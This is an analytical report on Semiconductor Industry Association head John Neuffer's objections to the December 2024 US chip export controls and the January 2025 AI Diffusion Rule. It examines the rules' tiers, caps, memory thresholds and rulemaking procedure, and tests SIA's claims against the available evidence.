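# John Neuffer's criticism of the AI Diffusion Rule and the late-2024 chip export controls

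## Neuffer, the SIA and the December 2024 controls on chipmaking equipment and memory

John Neuffer is president and chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of the US chip industry. In the last seven weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, the US government issued two large packages of export rules that affected SIA's members. The first, announced on 2 December 2024, tightened controls on the machines that make advanced chips and on the memory that AI processors need. The second, released on 13 January 2025 and known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips and sorted countries into three tiers. SIA objected to the second far more loudly than to the first. It based both objections on its long-standing argument that restricting American firms but not their foreign rivals makes the United States lose its lead in chips without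 making the country safer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said in comments to the government on 14 March 2025 that its members account for more than 99% of the US industry by revenue, and that it also represents nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. It also said that roughly 70% of the industry's revenue comes from customers overseas, and that companies spend about 20% of revenue on research and development. A rule that closes a foreign market therefore directly reduces the revenue of SIA's members, and SIA argues that it also reduces funding for American research. SIA accepts export controls as "necessary tools" for national security, but wants Washington to impose them jointly with the other countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. SIA's financial interest does not make it wrong, but its claims about lost customers need supporting figures.

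### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its main tool is the licence, which allows an exporter to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. For some destinations BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", which in practice comes close to a ban. Exporters also need a licence to supply controlled items to the foreign companies and other organisations on the Entity List. BIS often acts through an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before it opens to public comment.

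The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, dates it to 1959. The rule is important for chips because the big Asian chipmakers use American machines in their factories, which lets Washington block sales from Taiwan or South Korea to China.

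Neuffer had commented on an earlier use of the foreign direct product rule. On 15 May 2020, under the first Trump administration, BIS extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods bound for the Chinese company Huawei, as the law firm Covington explained in *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020). In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020), issued the same day, Neuffer was concerned about "uncertainty and disruption" in the supply chain, but thought the rule "less damaging" to US firms than the very broad approaches the government had considered before.

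Three months later BIS widened the rule, and Neuffer, who had been willing to accept a narrow control, objected. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's second *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020), dated 17 August, he said he was "surprised and concerned" by the administration's "sudden shift" away from a narrower approach. He added that sales of non-sensitive commercial products to China pay for research in the United States. He was criticizing a Republican administration, four years before the Biden rules.

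### What the December 2024 rule did

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the package in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The interim final rule placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for etching, depositing, cleaning and inspecting the layers of a chip. It also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and three types of software tool, and created two foreign direct product rules. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The rules took effect on the day of the announcement, but compliance with some provisions was not required until 31 December.

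The two new foreign direct product rules have different triggers. One covers specified foreign-made equipment when the exporter knows it is going to China, Macau or another country in a restricted group that includes Russia and Iran. The other covers a much longer list of equipment, but only when certain firms that BIS has marked on the Entity List are involved. Either rule can apply to a machine because of a single chip inside it, if that chip's maker used US equipment. In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this a remarkable expansion, noting that even a tool that a Chinese firm built entirely with Chinese chips would, in 2024, have contained chips made on American machines.

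BIS exempted 33 countries from some of the equipment restrictions, including Japan and most of the EU, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Firms exporting from a country with controls equivalent to the American ones were also exempt from the rule's extended jurisdiction. SIA had long complained that rivals step in when US firms have to leave a market. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave the same concern as her reason in remarks quoted by CSIS, saying she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. The rule provided part of the level playing field SIA had asked for, although Washington relied partly on claiming jurisdiction over other countries' exports and only partly on agreement.

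The December 2024 controls also added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly. With slow memory, the processor sits idle much of the time waiting for data. CSIS cited an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. The controls of 2022 and 2023 had restricted AI processors but left HBM largely unrestricted, so Huawei could buy foreign HBM for its Ascend AI chips.

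BIS based the new limit on memory bandwidth density, which is bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimetres. According to CSIS, the country-wide ban applies above 3.3. A stack of 100 square millimetres would reach that threshold at 330 gigabytes per second. HBM2, a generation from 2016, can still be sold to China under tight restrictions on its users and uses, but everything newer is banned. The ban does not cover memory already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China its H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with the 2023 rules.

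BIS said the controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair China's effort to build its own chip industry. China responded within a day. The Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "abusing export controls", the Global Times reported. Beijing also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricted graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Four Chinese industry associations urged companies to reconsider buying American chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated their statements in *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions*. It noted that the Communist Party controls all such associations, so their statements should be read as the leadership's view.

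### What SIA said about it

SIA's public reaction was mild and aimed mostly at Beijing. In a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express, *US chips are 'no longer safe'* (2024), the association called the Chinese appeals "unhelpful" and the claim that American chips were unsafe "simply inaccurate". It repeated that export controls should be "narrow and targeted" and asked both governments to avoid further escalation. Neuffer himself appears to have made no public statement on the December rule. SIA's *Latest News* page lists no release about the rule between 19 November 2024 and 13 January 2025, though SIA issued two releases in the first week of December welcoming government subsidies for chip companies.

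SIA's restraint in December 2024 was unusual. When BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) warned the same day against "overly broad, unilateral controls". SIA gave no reason for responding differently in 2024, but it may have held back because the December rule divided its members' interests. CSIS pointed out that the memory ban helped Nvidia by cutting Huawei off from HBM without restricting the H20, whereas equipment makers stood to lose Chinese customers.

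BIS first set a deadline of 31 January 2025 for comments on the December rule, then extended it to 14 March (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The docket for the rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), records 13 comments, a small number for a rule of this reach. SIA filed formal comments on 28 February. It addressed the December rule again on 14 March, in comments on the foundry due diligence rule of 16 January, which amended the December text and added new duties for chip factories.

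In its March comments, SIA made only one request about the December text, which was that BIS add the words "specially designed" to control entry 3D992.b. The entry covers design software for combining several pieces of silicon in one package, and the added words would limit it to products made for that purpose. Without them, SIA argued, the entry could cover ordinary computer-aided design programs and general-purpose solvers for consumer electronics. BIS had said in January that it was adding the same words to neighbouring entries for consistency, and SIA called their omission from 3D992.b a drafting error. That is an inference, because the BIS passage SIA quoted names 3D992.a and not 3D992.b, but it is a reasonable one, and BIS could correct the entry with a one-line change.

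SIA's requests on the foundry due diligence rule were just as practical and did not dispute the purpose of the controls. The rule requires factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, and so need a licence, unless an approved party attests otherwise. SIA asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which are well below the rule's threshold of 30 billion and unlikely to be used to train AI. It also pointed out that in some cases a factory needs the packaging firm's attestation about the finished chip before it may ship the wafer to that firm. The packaging firm cannot examine the finished chip until it has received and packaged the wafer.

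SIA went further in its general remarks, asking the Commerce Department for a comprehensive evaluation of whether past chip controls had met their specific national security aims, what they had cost US industry, and whether other tools might work better. It also wanted the government to revive an advisory subcommittee on export policy that the Biden administration had promised but never delivered. The *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors*, from July 2023, had already urged the administration to hold off on new restrictions until it had consulted industry more.

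Early notice has a drawback that SIA did not address. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM controls were probably coming, and by early August, according to CSIS, Chinese firms were stockpiling the memory on a massive scale. CSIS counted the lag before the controls arrived among the greatest weaknesses of the American approach. The case for a review is easier to accept, because reviewing old rules gives nobody a chance to stockpile.

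### The "design out" argument

SIA's most consequential request was that the department examine how far foreign customers "design out" American chips, that is, redesign their products to work without them. A manufacturer may do this because it fears that a later rule will cut off supply, or because the American part brings the whole product under US jurisdiction.

SIA had made this argument before, in weaker terms. In comments on the October 2022 controls, which the trade site EMSNow reported in *SIA Comments*, it said that complexity and uncertainty "can lead" foreign companies to design out US products. By March 2025 it stated as fact that the rules were "causing many customers around the globe to shift reliance" to suppliers outside the United States. It named no customer and cited no sales figures or study. One page later it asked the Commerce Department to find out how much this was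 happening. That is a fair request, since the government has access to confidential data, but SIA's members know which orders they have lost, and SIA could have collected and published the totals.

Independent analysts support part of the claim. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS (2024) argued two weeks before the December rule that the existing controls gave China a reason to develop its own chipmaking tools and to buy more from third countries, at the expense of US technological leadership. Rhodium Group, in *Slaying Self-Reliance*, similarly judged that the controls up to December had set off rampant stockpiling of foreign equipment and sped up China's drive to replace it. Retaliation has also done measurable damage. After an earlier round of US controls, China barred Micron from selling to key domestic industries, and Reuters reported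 that the ban affected a low-double-digit percentage of the company's revenue.

Other evidence suggests that the controls did not cause the shift. CSIS noted in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that the Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden controls, and that its competitor AMEC had state investment as early as 2015. Drawing on an analysis by Bernstein Research, CSIS added that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls. If that is right, Beijing meant to replace American suppliers in any case, and the controls mainly affected how quickly it did so. The controls also limited China's output of advanced chips. In its analysis of the December rule, CSIS observed that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of advanced wafers a month but remained stuck in the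 low tens of thousands.

Nvidia's H20 comes closest in this evidence to a real case of customers leaving an American chip, but the cause is unclear. Nvidia at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for $12 billion. In August it reportedly stopped taking new orders, while firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba were looking to Huawei's chips or designing their own. US controls had weakened the H20, which fits SIA's account. But the Chinese government had also reportedly told companies to buy less from Nvidia, and smugglers were offering better Nvidia chips.

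All of this evidence concerns China, and much of it concerns chipmaking equipment. SIA's claim was about chip customers "around the globe", but neither SIA nor these analysts offered a measurement for buyers in Europe, India or the Gulf. The broadest available figure gives the claim little support. In comments on a separate investigation into chip imports, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) put the US share of worldwide chip sales at 50.7% in May 2025, two and a half years after the first of the Biden controls. This total could hide losses in particular products or countries, and design choices made in 2025 may take years to affect sales.

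## January 2025: the objection to a rule issued days before a change of president

SIA began objecting to the AI Diffusion Rule before the government published it. On 20 December 2024, after press reports of the plan, it signed a protest letter with four other technology groups: TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). The letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), went to Biden's chief of staff, Jeffrey Zients, and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. The groups argued that "strict country caps" on chip sales would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the caps, since exporters would have to add up global sales, including those of foreign competitors,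 and BIS lacked the resources to run a worldwide licensing system. They complained that officials had not properly consulted the affected companies.

In a statement on Monday 6 January, SIA said that it was "deeply concerned by the unprecedented scope and complexity" of the planned rule and that the government had developed it "without industry input", as Clarke reported in *SIA, Nvidia slam proposed global restrictions on US AI chip exports*. It asked the administration either to issue a proposed rule or to "hand over the policymaking process" (quoted in Fox News's *Biden looks to limit AI product exports*) to Donald Trump's incoming team. ITI also asked for a proposed rule, in a 7 January letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Reuters obtained, according to BusinessWorld's *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*.

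BIS released the rule on 13 January, a week before Trump's inauguration. It imposed a worldwide licensing requirement, with broad exemptions for 18 allies and caps on sales to most other countries. SIA published Neuffer's statement at 7:15 that morning. In a letter dated the same day, SIA and five other trade groups asked Biden to stop his officials from issuing any more last-minute rules. Only the statement was in Neuffer's own name.

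### Neuffer's statement

In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), Neuffer said he was "deeply disappointed" that a policy shift of this size was being "rushed out the door days before a presidential transition". Officials denied that they had hurried. Sullivan told reporters that agencies had met repeatedly over eight months to write the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), likewise called it the product of "a broad interagency process". Eight months of drafting is not hasty, but Neuffer's complaint about timing still holds, because the administration finished so late that its own appointees would be gone before most comments came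 in, and other people would have to correct their mistakes.

He also said the rule came "without any meaningful input from industry". In a statement on 6 January, SIA alleged both that there was no industry input at all and that there was no "meaningful consultation". By April, in formal comments on the rule, it objected only that BIS had acted "without formal industry consultation". That narrower claim is true, because BIS published no draft and took no public comments before issuing the rule. CCIA (2025) made the same point on the day of release.

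It is harder to establish whether companies had any meaningful input in private. Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers, and Sullivan said officials had taken account of private-sector views at each stage. In their reported remarks, neither named a company they had consulted or a provision they had changed as a result. Some large companies evidently knew a good deal about the text, though this does not show that officials had asked for their views. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, attacked it in detail on 5 January. He and Nvidia's Ned Finkle both described a document of about 200 pages. The published version had 168, so Breaking Defense, in *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025), inferred that they had seen a different version.

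Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official under Biden, told Breaking Defense that, as he understood it, the government had lengthened the comment period because of industry concerns. But the rule kept the country caps that SIA and its allies had criticized in December. SIA could fairly say that the government had not accepted its main objection, which is a weaker charge than saying the government had not listened.

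Neuffer's remaining claim was that the rule risked "unintended and lasting damage" by "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". He named no market or competitor and gave no figure. He was more cautious than Glueck, who predicted that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent, but without such specifics his claim cannot be tested. A test would have to show whether buyers whom the rule kept from American chips could get comparable ones elsewhere, and in what numbers. In April SIA asked that future controls rest on a "verifiable assessment" of this question, which suggests that it had no such assessment to offer in January.

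The statement does not mention tiers or caps, although SIA had signed a letter against caps three weeks earlier and Nvidia was attacking the "country cap" policy by name. Unlike ITI, Neuffer did not ask for the rule to be withdrawn, and he offered to work with "leaders in Washington" on a way forward. SIA did not explain these choices, but objecting to how Biden's officials had acted let Neuffer avoid opposing controls that Trump's officials might want to keep. Nobody outside Trump's circle knew that week whether he would keep the rule, and Horowitz thought it was "very difficult to say" what would happen.

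### The alternatives SIA proposed

SIA's two alternatives would have had quite different legal effects from the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect on 13 January, with public comment to follow. Exporters had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after formal publication, to comply with most of it. Some security requirements for data centres did not apply until 15 January 2026.

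When an agency proposes a rule, it publishes a draft and collects comments, and nobody has to comply until it issues a final rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used this procedure for AI only four months earlier. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed that companies report on their development of advanced models and computing clusters, and BIS took comments until 11 October. This shows that BIS could consult first on a sensitive AI matter, but the comparison is imperfect because a reporting duty, unlike an export control, gives nobody a reason to stockpile chips.

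Leaving the matter to the next administration would have put even less in place, with no official draft and no deadline for comments. Trump's officials could have started again or dropped the idea.

If the new administration did nothing, a proposed rule or a handover would have led to no new controls, whereas the interim final rule would start worldwide licensing on 15 May, the day the comment period closed. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out this overlap in April and filed its comments a month early to give officials time to change course. In May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

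### What the law required

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and then wait before the rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from all three steps. Three days after the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on that exemption in its foundry due diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS added that the Administrative Procedure Act has its own exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule under the same 2018 Act, so it had no legal duty to seek comments first.

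The exemption also weakens a technical argument in the December letter. The five groups had heard that the government classed the planned rule as "not economically significant". They thought this implausible for an industry worth many times the $200 million threshold, and argued that the proper label would have required public participation. The Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) marks the published rule as "significant", a broader category that also includes rules below the economic threshold. In either case, the threshold came from an executive order, which left the exemption in the statute intact.

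Industry had better support in another part of the 2018 Act, which calls for BIS rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely". BIS quoted those words in the AI Diffusion Rule to justify giving companies time to study the text before they had to comply. Publishing a draft would have been more transparent but less timely.

BIS had also used this procedure for its chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, which were all interim final rules. When the first of these came out, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) said it was assessing the effects and urged the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and with international partners. It did not object to the lack of prior comment. SIA could reasonably ask for more consultation in 2025, because the earlier controls were aimed chiefly at China, while the new rule set terms for sales to nearly every country,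 including many friendly ones. Chip companies deal every day with buyers in dozens of countries, and officials in Washington cannot easily judge how those buyers will respond to a cap.

### Urgency and the 120-day delay

Biden's officials answered the charge of haste by pointing to the long comment period. Raimondo called it "extraordinary" (Defense One, 2025) and told reporters that she fully expected the next administration to consider changes as a result of the comments (Stoddart, *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security*, 2025). BIS also scheduled an online public briefing for 15 January (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule's docket lists 67 comments.

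One official defended the decision not to wait, telling reporters that "time is really of the essence" because estimates put American AI models only six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. The official also warned that delay would lead to "significant stockpiling", and said that Huawei had once bought enough chips for years of telecom base stations before strict controls applied to it.

Chinese firms had hoarded HBM in 2024 after press reports of coming controls, so stockpiling was a real danger. But the government's own timetable weakened this argument against a comment period. Buyers could read about the planned chip rule from December, and the published text gave them four more months to order before the new licence requirement applied. Chips already in transit on 15 May could still be delivered without a new licence until 16 June. A 120-day comment period before the rule took effect would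 have given buyers much the same opportunity.

An interim final rule set a fixed end date for stockpiling. Under a proposed rule, buyers could have kept stockpiling until Trump's officials issued a final version, which they might never have done. This was a good reason for someone who thought the controls necessary to prefer the interim final rule. It does not explain why the administration, which had worked on the text for eight months, could not have asked for comments earlier. Officials might answer that publishing a draft earlier would have started the stockpiling earlier, but news of the plan leaked anyway.

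### The letter to Biden

The six groups (SIA, ITI, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council, the equipment makers' group SEMI and the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council) went further than Neuffer. In the National Foreign Trade Council's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), they accused the administration of an "unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms". They said agencies were issuing rules "without following federal rulemaking processes", but that claim misstates the law on export controls.

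"Unprecedented" is also too strong. BIS had issued major chip controls without prior comment in 2022 and 2023, and CSIS pointed out that the first Trump administration made major changes to chip export policy in its final months. But the 2022 and 2023 controls did not come at the end of a presidency, and a term's final months leave more time for corrections than its final week. A worldwide licensing system issued seven days before a change of president may well have been new. The groups' claim would have been much harder to dispute if they had limited it to that.

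The groups were also inaccurate about timing. They accused Biden of issuing rules "with immediate effect" that called for "immediate compliance". That was true of much of the December package, but exporters had four months before most duties under the AI Diffusion Rule began. The letter's main request, that officials "immediately cease publication" of last-minute rules, came too late to stop the AI rule, which the groups acknowledged BIS had published earlier that day. The request could only have stopped a further rule that they expected within days.

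The groups understood that this further rule would expand the December controls and "even more strictly control high bandwidth memory" (HBM). It appeared on 16 January as the foundry due diligence rule and tightened the treatment of memory indirectly. BIS widened its definition of advanced DRAM, the type of memory chip that manufacturers stack to make HBM. That definition determines which memory factories in China face limits on equipment and on help from Americans. None of the amendments that BIS listed changed the bandwidth threshold for exporting HBM.

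In October 2022 BIS set the threshold for DRAM at an "18 nm half-pitch or below", a measure of how finely a factory can print its circuits. In December 2024 it replaced this with memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. These figures came from an industry roadmap and were based on a theoretical model. Real factories working at that level made chips with larger cells and lower density, so the new definition missed some of the plants BIS had meant to cover. The January rule changed the limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added chips with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link stacked memory.

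A Reuters report that Nenni reposted in *Chip industry groups slam expected rules in private letter to Biden* described the likely effect more accurately than the letter did. A source told Reuters that the rule could reverse an interpretation under which Lam Research, which sells equipment to Chinese memory makers, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue. The wider DRAM definition fits that account and suggests that the cost would fall more on toolmakers than on companies selling HBM.

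The groups also complained that officials had developed the rule without letting the public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not invite comments before issuing the rule, but it accepted them afterwards until 14 March. BIS wrote the rule's main provisions, on how factories should check the chips they make for customers, in response to what it called "a common request" in comments on the October 2022 controls and later rules. Comments on a rule already in effect could therefore influence policy, although in this case companies waited more than two years for the result.

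## The objection to country tiers and caps

On April 15, 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed eleven pages of comments opposing the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers and caps. SIA had previously focused on how Biden's officials issued the rule rather than on what it contained. The comments came from SIA, not from Neuffer personally, but they add some of the detail missing from his brief January statement.

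### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its worldwide licence requirement for some destinations. Tier 1 had 18 members: twelve NATO allies, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Subsidiaries of companies based outside Tier 1 did not qualify. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its existing near-ban on sales to them. All other countries were in Tier 2.

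BIS capped each Tier 2 country at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. It would review licence applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and with a "policy of denial" after that. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for AI work, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s.

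Small orders did not count against the cap. Each buyer outside Tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The White House, in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell below this limit, but gave no figure.

BIS also offered two authorisations to data-centre operators that met strict security and reporting conditions. A company from the United States or another Tier 1 country could become a Universal Validated End User and build data centres in Tier 2 without a licence for each shipment. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from Tier 2 could apply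 to become National Validated End Users, one country at a time. Their allowance rose each quarter until early 2027.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after a security agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National operator, per company and country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
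| National operator, per company and country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons for worldwide licensing. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls, and BIS wanted the large clusters of chips that train the most advanced models to stay in low-risk places. Sullivan said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep such clusters in the United States and "closely allied countries".

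BIS said the rule would not affect the "vast majority of AI technology". SIA called this "simply incorrect" and said the controls also covered consumer products for uses such as gaming and education. SIA was right that the licence requirement depended on a chip's performance, not its use. But BIS also extended an existing exception for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres to every country outside Tier 3. Exporters could therefore generally ship a powerful gaming card to Poland without a licence. SIA mentioned this exception only when asking BIS to simplify it.

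### The NATO allies in Tier 2

SIA wanted BIS to use the country groups already in US export regulations, particularly groups A:5 and A:6, which it described as low-risk countries broadly aligned with American policy. It argued that a new list makes compliance harder for both companies and officials. It also complained that BIS had "inexplicably" put more than twenty NATO allies, such as Poland and Czechia, in Tier 2. The correct number is 19, which does not affect the complaint; NATO has 32 members, and 13 of them (the United States and the twelve in Tier 1) had no cap.

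BIS said it had chosen Tier 1 countries because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion (the rerouting of chips to forbidden buyers) and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not say which of these criteria Poland had not met. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS inferred that Washington wanted partners whose enforcement matched its own, and that it saw some friendly countries in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. That may be right, but BIS could have published its reasons.

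SIA's remedy would have created a different problem, because group A:6 includes Singapore. The AI developer Anthropic filed its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 29 April 2025 in support of the rule. According to Anthropic, Singaporean prosecutors alleged that local firms had run a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

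Another of Anthropic's examples supports the rule less well. A South Korean company sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, to China between 2020 and 2023. South Korea was in Tier 1, so no cap would have applied. The chips were worth about $226 each, so they are very unlikely to have been the AI processors that BIS was trying to control. Anthropic agreed with SIA that the tiers needed work, and suggested letting countries with strong security and export controls move up.

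### The same cap for India and Luxembourg

SIA objected that BIS had set the same cap for every Tier 2 country regardless of size, citing India and Luxembourg. The cap works out to roughly one H100 for every 13 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India.

BIS described the caps as a default and expected large users to seek authorised status instead. Several national operators could work in one country, each with its own allowance. Three in India could together have had the equivalent of 960,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to the country cap. A cap based on population would also have served BIS's security aims poorly, because training an advanced model takes as many chips in India as in Luxembourg. But that reasoning supports limiting the size of each cluster more than it supports limiting a country's total, because chips used by banks and hospitals also count towards the country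 cap.

SIA did not mention Malaysia, which CSIS judged the rule would hit harder than any other country. Using data from SemiAnalysis, CSIS expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Oracle, whose executive Ken Glueck had attacked the rule in January, planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027, which would let it use large data centres outside China.

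### Hoarding and the cloud companies

SIA predicted that companies would apply for licences early and for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. BIS had made it difficult to reserve chips that nobody intended to buy. Applicants had to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, BIS would generally license only the quantity on the order, and most licences would expire after a year. Companies would still have had a reason to apply first, because they could make the order conditional on the licence, and because BIS counted chips against the cap when it licensed them, not when they arrived.

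SIA also said a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap. This is wrong for authorised operators. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the plain-text copy of the regulations in the online archive AGORA, states that national operators' allowances "do not count towards or impact country allocations". BIS did not repeat this for universal operators, the category open to the big American cloud companies. But it counted only chips "licensed" to a country towards its cap, and universal operators did not need individual licences. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a law-firm analysis, also concluded that their chips did not count.

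SIA's scenario was still possible if a cloud company bought chips under ordinary licences, for instance while it waited for authorised status. The rule was unclear about how the cap would apply to such a company. One clause gave a presumption of approval to any buyer headquartered in the United States or a Tier 1 country, and another applied the cap to exports to any Tier 2 country, so both covered an American cloud company in Malaysia.

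SIA's other complaint about cloud companies was that universal status would create a "global oligopoly". This is in some tension with the first complaint, since the chips of a large company with that status would not count towards a country's cap, leaving it to smaller competitors. But those competitors would have had to share about 50,000 chips per country, while the White House expected the 7% allowance to give each universal operator hundreds of thousands of chips abroad. CSIS thought the application process also favoured the large companies, which already had most of the necessary compliance systems.

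SIA also objected that BIS had limited how much computing power American operators could build abroad without doing anything to help them build at home. Anthropic considered the limit one of the rule's strengths. It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build at full scale both at home and overseas, and that foreign governments were offering large sums to attract data centres. According to the SemiAnalysis data that CSIS used, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and the United States and Tier 1 countries together had more than three quarters. The limits therefore roughly matched the existing distribution of capacity and would mainly have affected companies that wanted to expand faster abroad than at home.

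### Fixed limits and faster chips

SIA reported that the TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, and that these members expected it to double or triple again in future products. SIA used this figure, the only one in the comments that comes from members' own business, to argue that the small-order exception was already out of date. The exception would cover 1,700 H100s but only about 425 chips that were four times as powerful. CSIS similarly calculated that the country cap would allow about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,200 of the GB300.

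The falling numbers of chips are a little misleading because TPP measures computing power, and 13,200 GB300s can do about as much work as 50,000 H100s. A Tier 2 country would have kept the same computing power but fallen further behind countries without a cap. BIS wanted Tier 2 to stay behind, so it set the national operators' allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need, and raised them as that size grew. Anthropic argued that the rule's strategic benefits would "compound with time" as chips improved.

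SIA's point is stronger for the small-order exception. The White House said such orders came especially from universities, medical institutions and research organisations, whose needs also grow as AI improves, yet BIS set no schedule for raising the limit. Anthropic wanted the limit lowered because it let a buyer order about $40 million of chips without review. The figures support Anthropic's concern about smuggling, since thirty buyers using the full exception could together obtain more than a country's entire cap in one year, and none of those chips would count against the cap.

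BIS had tried to prevent this by treating companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer and by excluding sales through distributors. SIA objected to both measures. It said the first gave "ultimate consignee", a standard term in export law, a second, conflicting meaning. But under the standard meaning, which depends on who receives the goods, a company could have multiplied its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. SIA had a better case on distributors. It said manufacturers usually know who will use such complex equipment even when a distributor sells it, and BIS could have allowed those sales if the manufacturer certified the final user.

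### Counting chips during manufacture

SIA's most technical objection concerned chips that cross borders during production. In its hypothetical example, a batch of chips has computing power of 0.9 million TPP, equal to about 57 H100s. Companies may make the wafers, the thin discs that hold many chips, in one country and package and assemble the chips in others. If BIS counts the full 0.9 million in each of three countries, the total is 2.7 million.

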